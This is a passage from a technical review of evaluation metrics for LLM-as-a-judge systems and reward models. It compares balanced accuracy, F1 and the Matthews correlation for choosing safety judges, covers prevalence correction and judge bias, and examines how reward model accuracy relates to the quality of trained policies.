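|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

According to the main text, choosing a judge by accuracy or F1 produces 30% to 50% more ranking error, but by the table's figures, accuracy doubles the loss and F1 nearly triples it. The settings are also unclear, because the main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.

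The simulation probably exaggerates the disadvantage of F1. With recall and false positive rate both drawn from 0 to 1, half the judges are worse than chance and tend to rank models in the wrong order. Such a judge can still get a high F1 by flagging many examples. If half the labelled examples are violations, a judge that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667, the same as one that catches half the violations with no false alarms. A developer choosing among real judges would rarely have a candidate worse than chance.

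F1's last place also depends on the settings. When Collot and colleagues varied the number of responses per model, balanced accuracy chose the best judge 2 to 5 percentage points more often than F1 or macro-F1, and at least 10 points more often than accuracy once the samples were reasonably large. Accuracy did worst in that experiment, and also when violations made up only 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set. Balanced accuracy had the smallest ranking loss in every variation they tried, so its lead over these three metrics is fairly solid within the simulation. They didn't include the Matthews correlation.

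The simulated models were also easy to tell apart. Two rates drawn at random between 1% and 50% differ by 16 percentage points on average, but a developer comparing two versions of one model may need to detect a difference of one or two points.

### Sampling noise

The argument for J leaves out sampling noise. If a judge checked unlimited responses and had the same error rates on every model, any J above zero would be enough to rank the models correctly. The size of J matters only because samples are finite, and then the amount of noise matters too.

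Suppose a judge checks $n$ responses from each of two models with similar violation rates. The standard error of the difference between the reported rates is about $\sqrt{2y(1-y)/n}$. Dividing the expected difference by this gives

$$\frac{J\,\Delta x}{\sqrt{2y(1-y)/n}} = \Delta x\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\cdot\frac{J}{\sqrt{y(1-y)}}$$

Only the last factor depends on the judge. A judge that raises many false alarms has a higher $y$ and therefore more noise, which can outweigh a higher J. Collot and colleagues did not calculate this factor, but their published counts are enough to do so:

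| True violation rate | Judge A | Judge B | Cost of choosing the weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.69 | 1.76 | 9% more responses with A |
| 8.3% | 1.55 | 1.53 | 2% more responses with B |
| 30% | 1.31 | 1.18 | 22% more responses with B |

Judge A is slightly better when 8.3% of responses are violations and Judge B is better when 2% are, but balanced accuracy favors Judge A in both cases. Choosing the worse judge makes little difference here, much less than using an imperfect judge instead of perfect labels. To detect a rise from 8% to 10% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 16,700 responses per model with Judge A, 17,100 with Judge B and 3,200 with perfect labels.

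The factor equals the Matthews correlation divided by $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, and this divisor is the same for every judge. So the Matthews correlation at the prevalence of the models being compared ranks judges by their power to detect a small difference. This is why A and B swap ranks at a violation rate of 7.0% on both measures.

It also casts doubt on the other example from Collot and colleagues, who say that balanced accuracy correctly identifies Judge C as better than Judge D. With violations at 20%, as in that example, the factor is 0.88 for Judge C and 1.02 for Judge D, so a developer using Judge C would need about a third more responses to detect the same small difference. Judge D catches fewer violations, but it raises no false alarms, so its reported rates are much less noisy.

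### Recovering the true rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can solve the prevalence equation for $x$:

$$x = \frac{y-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. If Judge A flags 25% of a new model's responses, the estimated violation rate is (0.25 − 0.145) / 0.614, or 17.1%. With this correction, either judge would give the correct rate on average, so Judge B no longer has an advantage for publishing a single rate.

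It does not make differences between models easier to detect. Dividing by J restores a true difference to its full size but enlarges the noise by the same factor. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that also includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For $n$ test responses and a calibration set with $m_1$ true positives and $m_0$ true negatives, it is

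$$\text{Var}(\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + (1-x)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + x^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

Dividing the first term by J squared gives the sampling noise from the power calculation. The other two terms shrink only if people label more examples.

With Judge A's 1,000 labelled responses, those two terms alone produce a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points around a corrected estimate of 8.3%, even if the judge checks an unlimited number of new responses. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, although the labelled set contains eleven times as many harmless responses as violations. Judge B's interval is almost the same, at ±3.7 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set and using it to decide how many more examples of each class to label.

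The correction fails when a judge misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a recall of about 0.2 that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. On one set of conversations it reported no defects, so the formula could not recover a positive rate. If it had reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would have been between 29% and 56%, assuming no false alarms. The paper presents that range only as an illustration, because it measured recall on types of defect and the formula requires recall on individual turns.

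### Judges with different error rates for different models

The prevalence equation and its correction both assume that the judge has the same recall and false positive rate on every model being compared. Collot and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, since judges can favor their own outputs or those of related models. Their simulation can't test the assumption because each simulated judge has fixed error rates.

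Even a small difference in a judge's false positive rate between two models can make the corrected estimates rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Judge A's false positive rate is 14.5% on one model and 17% on another, perhaps because the second model discusses dangerous topics more openly without breaking the policy. The first model's true violation rate is 8.3% and the second's is 6.3%, so the second is safer. The judge flags 19.6% of the first model's responses and 20.7% of the second's. Correcting both with the 14.5% rate gives estimates of 8.3% for the first model and 10.1% for the second.

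The correction subtracts the same number from both reported rates and divides both by the same J. If J is positive, this can't change their order, so the correction does not cause this reversal. But it widens the false gap from 1.1 points in the reported rates to 1.8 in the corrected ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much J varies between models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. The 95% intervals are for the difference in J.

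| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.25 to 0.02 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.46 to −0.13 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.51 to −0.19 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 4 being in the same family as Gemma 3 can't fully explain this, because Mistral Large had nearly the same difficulty. In the worst case, an estimate that used one correction for both models being compared ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

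The errors were less severe in mathematics. The two models differed in true accuracy by only 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. A developer comparing two similar models can't rely on a judge's J being roughly equal on both.

Fiedler also simulated a judge evaluating two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, with a J of 0.3 on one model and a higher J on the other. Once the J values differed by 0.3, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true difference in accuracy than the raw verdicts did, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

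Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. Two models can share a correction only if the interval for that difference includes zero, but this isn't sufficient, since the set of labels may be too small to detect a harmful difference. The interval also doesn't directly show whether both error rates match across the models. If recall and the false positive rate each rise by 5 points from one model to the next, J stays the same but the reported violation rate rises by 5 points.

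Correcting each model's rate separately avoids the assumption, but people must then label some of each model's responses. Fiedler found a different estimator, PPI++, more reliable than Rogan–Gladen in the simulations. PPI++ starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample of one model's responses. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's rate on the test responses and its rate on the labelled ones. The multiple is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies mainly on the human labels.

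Studies still often assume constant error rates because labels are expensive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. It measured the judge's recall (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs, then used these rates to correct the verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption as a limitation.

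A judge with a low false positive rate may be safer if error rates drift. Suppose two models both have a true violation rate of 8.3%, but the judge's false positive rate rises by a tenth of its value from one model to the next. Applying the same correction to both models would leave a false gap of 2.2 points with Judge A and 1.4 points with Judge B. False positive rates may not drift in proportion to their size, but if they do, Judge A's larger false gap counts against choosing it for its higher J.

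### Items with more than one reasonable rating

All these calculations assume that every response has a true label, but some responses don't, because the rating criteria leave room for interpretation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters see several answers as reasonable but must choose one. A rater asked whether a joke is toxic must answer "yes" or "no" in forced-choice rating, but may select both in response-set rating.

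Two raters, or a person and a judge, may both find either answer reasonable but choose differently when they have to pick one. Their forced choices would then conflict although they see the joke in the same way. Raters with different response sets, meaning the answers each finds reasonable, can also make the same forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices don't determine the response sets unless the task gives ambiguous items an answer of their own, such as a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it.

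They compared metrics by the judge each one would select, using 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, and nine commercial language models. The judges served two purposes:

- In content filtering, the system blocks a response if the share of raters who consider it, say, toxic reaches a threshold. A good judge leads to the same decisions as people's ratings do.
- In prevalence estimation, the system reports the share of responses that reach the threshold. A good judge reports about the same share as people would.

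Judges selected by the standard forced-choice approaches performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by a metric based on response sets. The first version of the paper reported a 34% shortfall on toxicity. Both figures are worst cases, and in some tasks selecting by the usual metrics led to the best judge. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest kappa also gave the most accurate prevalence estimates.

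The usual metrics (raw agreement, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha) reduce the human ratings of each item to the most common one. Suppose a system should block any response that at least 30% of people consider toxic. If 40% consider a response toxic, the system should block it, even though the most common rating is "not toxic". One judge rates the response toxic in 40% of repeated runs, and another in 1%. Raw agreement counts both as correct because both usually answer "not toxic", but only the first judge's rate is high enough for the system to block the response.

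A distributional metric compares the full shares instead. The best one in the study that used only forced choices was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human ratings to the judge's, where $h_k$ and $j_k$ are the shares of human and judge ratings that pick option $k$:

$$D(h\,\|\,j) = \sum_k h_k \log\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

The divergence is 0 for the first judge in the example and 1.18 for the second. Reversing the divergence, by swapping the people's and the judge's shares in the formula, lowers the second judge's value to 0.46, because the formula then gives little weight to an answer the judge almost never chooses. This probably helps explain why the reversed version did worse in the study. For the fluency of summaries, it selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose prevalence estimate had an error 28 percentage points larger than that of the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

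Distributional metrics can't fully solve the problem, because the shares still come from forced choices. If people who are torn between two answers tend to say "not toxic" and the judge tends to say "toxic", their shares will differ even when their response sets are the same. The most reliable metric for selecting a judge compared the share of people who included each option in their response set with the share of judge runs that did, and averaged the squared differences. It did almost as well when the researchers had both forced-choice and response-set ratings for only 100 items and used them to estimate the response sets for the rest.

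The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the human response sets under different assumptions about how often a person who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was nearly as good as the response-set metric until this probability reached 0.2 to 0.3, while kappa and raw agreement were already worse at lower values. The researchers could measure the same probability directly for the judges, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on fluency. If people are at the low end of that range, a distributional metric on forced-choice ratings may be good enough.

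The 31% figure also can't be attributed to the formula alone, because the better metric uses different ratings too. The advantage of distributional metrics over kappa is better evidence of the formula's effect, because both use the same forced choices.

### Balanced accuracy or F1

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy and reject F1. This is the opposite of the advice for neuron labels, where F1 passed the sanity tests by Oikarinen and colleagues and balanced accuracy failed. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups want to use the number for different purposes.

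| | Judge for comparing models | Label for a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Desired result | Correct order of the models' violation rates | Accurate description of what activates the neuron |
| Effect of constant false alarms | Mostly cancels in the comparison | Makes the description wrong |
| Typical share of positives | 8.3% and 20% in the two examples | Often 0.1% or less |
| Source of that share | Partly how the team collected examples | How often the neuron activates |
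| Recommended metric | Balanced accuracy | F1 or correlation |

The neuron label that was twice too broad fits 100 active inputs and 100 others out of 100,000, so it is half wrong as a description. But someone could also use it as a judge, to compare how often the neuron activates in two collections of text. The false positives would add about 0.1 percentage points to both rates and cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the label's balanced accuracy of 0.9995 is a fair measure of how well it preserves the difference.

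Prevalence in a judge's labelled set is often arbitrary, so Collot and colleagues don't want it to affect the choice of judge. But for a neuron, prevalence is the activation rate, which on representative text is a property of the neuron, so a metric that depends on it uses relevant information.

Disagreement remains over judges for rare behavior. The overly broad label, which flags twice as many inputs as it should, preserves the difference between two collections of text almost perfectly, but the extra flags double the variance. Detecting the same small difference therefore takes about twice as many inputs as with a perfect label. Balanced accuracy barely reflects the need for more inputs, even though Collot and colleagues recommend it for comparisons.

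The same thing can happen with safety judges. Suppose 1% of responses are violations and a developer has to choose between two invented judges:

| | Sensitive judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.795 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Power factor, $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ | 2.58 | 4.72 |

Balanced accuracy clearly favors the sensitive judge, but detecting a small difference between models would take more than three times as many responses with that judge as with the cautious one. F1 favors the cautious judge, which is the better choice for this purpose.

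However, F1 is not a safe replacement. It ranks Judge B above Judge A until violations reach 11.5% of responses, even though A has more power once they reach 7.0%. When violations are common, F1 can also give a high score to a judge that flags every response and so can't compare models. Developers can avoid both errors by calculating the Matthews correlation at the violation rate they expect in the models. Besides that rate, they need only the judge's recall and false positive rate, but they have to assume that these two are the same for every model.

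The closest test of this disagreement is the simulation in which violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the labelled set. Balanced accuracy had the smallest ranking loss, but violations were rare only in the labelled set. The models being compared had violation rates of up to 50%, so the result doesn't show which metric is better for choosing a judge when the behavior itself is rare.

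## Reward model accuracy and the policies it produces

Policy regret is how much worse a language model (the policy) does when trained on an imperfect reward instead of the true one. Measuring it takes two training runs, one with the reward model and one with the true reward, so most benchmarks instead report the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses.

### Accuracy on pairs

This accuracy is closely related to Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that subtracts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from the share of correctly ordered ones. If there are no ties,

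$$\tau = \text{accuracy} - (1-\text{accuracy}) = 2\cdot\text{accuracy} - 1$$

so the two metrics always rank reward models identically.

Comparing pairs of responses also avoids the class imbalance behind many of the earlier reversals. Every pair has one better and one worse response, so random scoring is 50% accurate on average. AUROC is also a pairwise accuracy, but it compares positives and negatives from anywhere in the dataset, while reward model accuracy compares only responses to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore score every answer to one prompt above every answer to another without lowering its accuracy.

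Grouping responses differently can reverse the ranking of two reward models. In RewardBench 2, each prompt outside one special category has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest. Random scoring succeeds 25% of the time. Suppose reward model E always ranks the correct response second, while reward model F ranks it first on half the prompts and last on the rest. E correctly orders two thirds of the correct-incorrect pairs and F only half, but F has a best-of-four accuracy of 50% and E has zero. F is therefore the better choice for anyone who uses only the top-scoring response.

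The special category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, Malik and colleagues also check the gaps between scores, which should be larger between right and wrong answers than between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 proxy-truth pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy on the first RewardBench with the share of the possible improvement it delivered:

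$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised for the proxy and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised for the true reward. Regret is the share of the improvement from $\pi_0$ to $\pi^*$ that $\pi$ does not achieve.

They optimised the policy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the weights to raise the reward model's score. The rank correlation between accuracy and delivered improvement was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

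A developer mainly wants to know whether the most accurate reward model produces the best policy. Wen and colleagues took the rank of the policy produced by the most accurate reward model and averaged its reciprocal. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, so the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy.

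These correlations are less certain than 90 pairs might suggest, because the pairs all come from ten similar reward models. An appendix reports a PPO correlation of 0.48 for the same reward models, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment, although neither result used a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Adding a moderate penalty raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67 but lowered the average reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40, so whether the penalty made accuracy more useful depends on which of these two measures a researcher uses.

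### Changing the formula or the responses

Wen and colleagues then replaced accuracy with other metrics, using five responses per prompt. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with delivered improvement. NDCG, a measure from search engines, gives more weight to the top of a ranking. The ξ correlation sorts responses by one reward and adds up the gaps between neighboring responses' ranks on the other reward.

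| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ξ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Apart from calibration error, the formulas give nearly the same correlations. Tau and accuracy on all pairs should have identical correlations when there are no ties, but theirs differ by 0.009 and 0.015. Ties were rare, so much of these differences is probably noise. ξ's lead over accuracy is only slightly larger than these differences.

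Going from two responses per prompt to five raised accuracy's correlation by 0.021 for best-of-n and 0.029 for PPO. The best change of formula raised it by 0.021 and 0.017, respectively. The extra responses also reduced the spread of the best-of-n correlation across resampled test sets from 0.039 to 0.015. More responses per prompt generally still helped when Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses fixed. With the number of human comparisons fixed instead, the benefit soon levelled off for best-of-n and was insignificant for PPO.

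How well accuracy predicted policy performance also depended on the quality of the test responses. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, it was most predictive on pairs of a good and a middling response, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Drawing the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently help.

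The subject of the prompts can matter more than any of these choices. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with improvement on mathematics, while accuracy on code prompts had a correlation of only 0.24. This pattern did not hold for PPO, where the correlation for mathematics prompts was 0.15.

### Calibration

Calibration error measures how far the probabilities implied by a reward model's scores are from the actual frequencies. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward model benchmarks overlook calibration and that this may help explain why the benchmarks predict training results poorly.

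The near-zero correlations in the table are evidence against calibration error as a remedy. Multiplying every score by ten changes the implied probabilities, and therefore the calibration error, but best-of-n still picks the same responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tend to score well on RewardBench 2, though the two rankings differ. That finding relates two benchmark scores, so it doesn't show that calibration predicts policy quality.

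### A Gaussian model of the link

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy should relate to over-optimisation in a simple case, where the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. They solved their equations numerically, but there is a closed form. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward. For two random responses, the differences in proxy reward and in true reward also have correlation $\rho$, and the probability that they have the same sign is

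$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

If a response's proxy score is $c$ above average, its true reward is on average $\rho^2 c$ above average, and the rest is noise. Proxy scores are $1/\rho$ times as spread out as true rewards, so the best of $n$ proxy scores is on average $1/\rho$ times as far above average as the best of $n$ true rewards. Since only $\rho^2$ of that lead is real, best-of-n selection by proxy score achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that selection by true reward would.

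| Accuracy | Share of proxy gain that is real ($\rho^2$) | Share of possible improvement delivered ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In this model, the more accurate proxy always gives the better policy, and stronger optimisation never lowers the true reward. Some of the real results were similar. True reward hardly fell under stronger best-of-n optimisation when the reward model trained on unflipped labels was treated as the truth. But it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when another reward model was treated as the truth, even though some proxies in the two cases had similar accuracy.

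True reward can fall like this when a proxy's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. Suppose a reward model orders every response correctly, except that it gives the top score to one terrible response in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. With four candidates per prompt, best-of-n picks a terrible response 0.4% of the time. With 1,280 candidates, the number Wen and colleagues used, it does so 72% of the time, and a Gaussian proxy with only 90% accuracy would be a far better choice.

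### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

Algorithms like PPO sample responses from the policy, compare their scores with the average, and make the above-average ones more likely. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, none is far from average and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses $y$ and $y'$ drawn from the policy:

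$$\text{Var}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

When the reward's variance is low, the gradient that drives training is small. The higher derivatives are small too, so training can't suddenly speed up. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times lower makes this minimum time ten times longer.

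An invented example with three responses shows how this can reverse a ranking by accuracy. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable parameter per response, the true reward $r^*$ initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_y p(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(r^*(y)-\bar r^*\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each response and bars mark averages over the policy.

| | Probability | True reward | Reward model G | Reward model H |
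|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 0.499 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middling response | 0.499 | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Terrible response | 0.002 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Pairs in the correct order | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1.00 |
| Initial rise in true reward | | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

Reward model G is perfectly accurate, but it gives nearly the same score to every response except the terrible one, which the policy almost never produces. Reward model H wrongly ranks the middling response below the terrible one, yet training on H initially improves the policy about a hundred times faster than training on G. Rescaling G's scores to a standard range wouldn't help, because they already run from −1 to 1.

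Razin and colleagues found the same effect in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated the scores of a strong existing reward model as the true reward and built a perfectly accurate copy with smaller gaps between scores. Over six passes through the training prompts, training on this copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models that correctly ordered 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs. In the first couple of passes, training on one of these less accurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did.

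After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy also had the lowest score on the first RewardBench. Policies trained with it gained the most in its own reward, but not in the true reward. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies, so no ranking that ignores the policy could have been right for all of them.

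The theory is about how fast a policy improves. The reward model's accuracy matters more in longer training runs, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may then get worse.

### Errors that help

Training on reward model H works better at first than training on the true reward because H gives the middling response a low score, which steers the policy away from it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this can happen in a simplified setting. If a middling response starts out much more likely than the best one, a policy trained on the true reward can settle on the middling response first and stay there for an arbitrarily long time.

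They saw something similar when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could lead it to learn both. But in some other cases, the model learned both quickly with half credit and failed without it.

Other errors do no harm, because a bad response that scores below the policy's average generally becomes less likely, even if it outscores a better one. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong order when every rejected response scores below that average. H's mistake isn't penalized under this metric, since the terrible response scores −0.5 and the policy's average is about zero. G and H both get perfect scores, so harm-aware accuracy still wouldn't show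 that G is slow.

They tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. It usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. They had measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so the weak results can't be due to a difference in prompts. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

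### Where accuracy predicts well

Best-of-n uses only the order of a reward model's scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, as Razin and colleagues note. Imperfect reward models can work well with best-of-n too. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result across the benchmarks was 0.87.

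This is strong evidence that RewardBench 2 separates good reward models from bad ones for best-of-n. It is weaker evidence about which of two models with similar scores is better, because the 113 models covered a wide range, and a correlation over a wide range can be high even if closely scored models often rank in the opposite order in best-of-n.

The same benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Others scored high but produced poor policies. Most of these came from a different model lineage than the policy, such as a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Reward models trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run also did worse.

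The top reward model on the leaderboard could therefore be the right choice for best-of-n but the wrong one for PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top model's training recipe to one's own base model. Low reward variance on an unfamiliar policy's responses could partly explain the lineage effect, but differences in what the two models learned could also explain it.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also supports accuracy as a metric for reward models used in training. The study used reward models to train language models with DPO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs, and people then compared the results on a crowdsourced platform. On human preference data, accuracy predicted these comparisons better than the Pearson correlation and two measures of how confidently a reward model separates responses. On benchmarks with right and wrong answers, AUROC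 correlated more strongly with the comparisons than accuracy did. A reward model's lower-bound score also seemed to predict them better than its average score, which suggests that one serious weakness can spoil training.

Accuracy may predict policy quality better under DPO because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can't generate and learn from new responses that the reward model overrates. The result is therefore compatible with the weaker correlations for PPO.

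The choice of test pairs may also explain part of the disagreement about accuracy. According to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, earlier researchers found rank correlations of −0.4 to 0.4 between scores on the first RewardBench and best-of-n results, and of 0 to 0.7 with a different benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), whose pairs test how well a reward model fits personal preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do.

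### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, in *R-Align*. RRM-32B was slightly more accurate on two benchmarks (74.7% against 74.1%, and 88.5% against 87.9%) and 0.1 points behind on a third. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

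RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B reached their correct answers differently. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each model's explanations gave the same main reasons as reference explanations. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A reward model could fail, for example, by picking the more sympathetic reply to an upset user because it had bullet points. A policy trained on that reward model could learn to write bullet points.

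One proposed metric, the fidelity score, counts a choice as correct only if both the answer and the explanation are right. Across the reward models tested in training, the fidelity score's correlation with the policy's average result was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy's correlation was 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that contrast seems to come from RRM-32B. The published results for the other six reward models are enough to recalculate the correlations without it:

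| Benchmark | Accuracy, with RRM-32B | Accuracy, without | Fidelity, with RRM-32B | Fidelity, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better, but accuracy now looks informative too. Accuracy missed one disastrous reward model, which is a serious failure, but that doesn't mean it can't rank the others. Six or seven models are too few to measure either correlation precisely.

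The fidelity score uses explanations and reference answers that accuracy ignores, so it differs from accuracy in its data as well as its formula. Gemini 3 Pro generated most of the references and also checked the explanations. A valid reason that differs from the reference can count as an error.

### Scores for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers use it to choose among finished solutions or to guide a search that builds a solution step by step. The classes are imbalanced again at the level of single steps, because correct steps usually outnumber incorrect ones.

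Suppose 100 solutions have ten steps each, and half of the solutions contain one wrong step. A process reward model that approves every step judges 95% of them correctly but flags no errors, so it is no use for choosing between solutions. A second model is useful for this because it flags 40 of the 50 wrong steps, though it also flags 60 correct ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 93%, but its F1 for errors is 0.53, compared with zero for the first model.

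Benchmarks such as ProcessBench score models on whether they locate the first error in a solution, rather than on each step separately. False alarms therefore lower the score much more. The second model in the example wrongly flags about 6% of correct steps. If its false alarms are independent, it will approve only about 52% of fully correct ten-step solutions.

ProcessBench scores predict practical results only moderately well. Liu and colleagues cite a rank correlation of about 0.52 between these scores and best-of-n results. In their own experiment, they used six process reward models to guide two policies on mathematics problems, with best-of-n and two kinds of step-by-step search. Skywork-PRM-7B had a middling ProcessBench score but came first in four of the six combinations of policy and method. Overall, though, practical results rose with ProcessBench scores, and Skywork-PRM-7B's result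 is limited evidence against the benchmark because the experiment included only six reward models.

Best-of-n results usually count only the final answer, so they can miss errors in the reasoning. In one early comparison described by Liu and colleagues, choosing solutions with a process reward model instead of one that scored whole solutions cut wrong final answers only from 14.8% to 14.1%, but cut reasoning errors from 4.4% to 3.5%, a much larger relative drop. The process reward model would therefore have a clearer advantage for a developer who needs sound reasoning than for one who needs only the answer.

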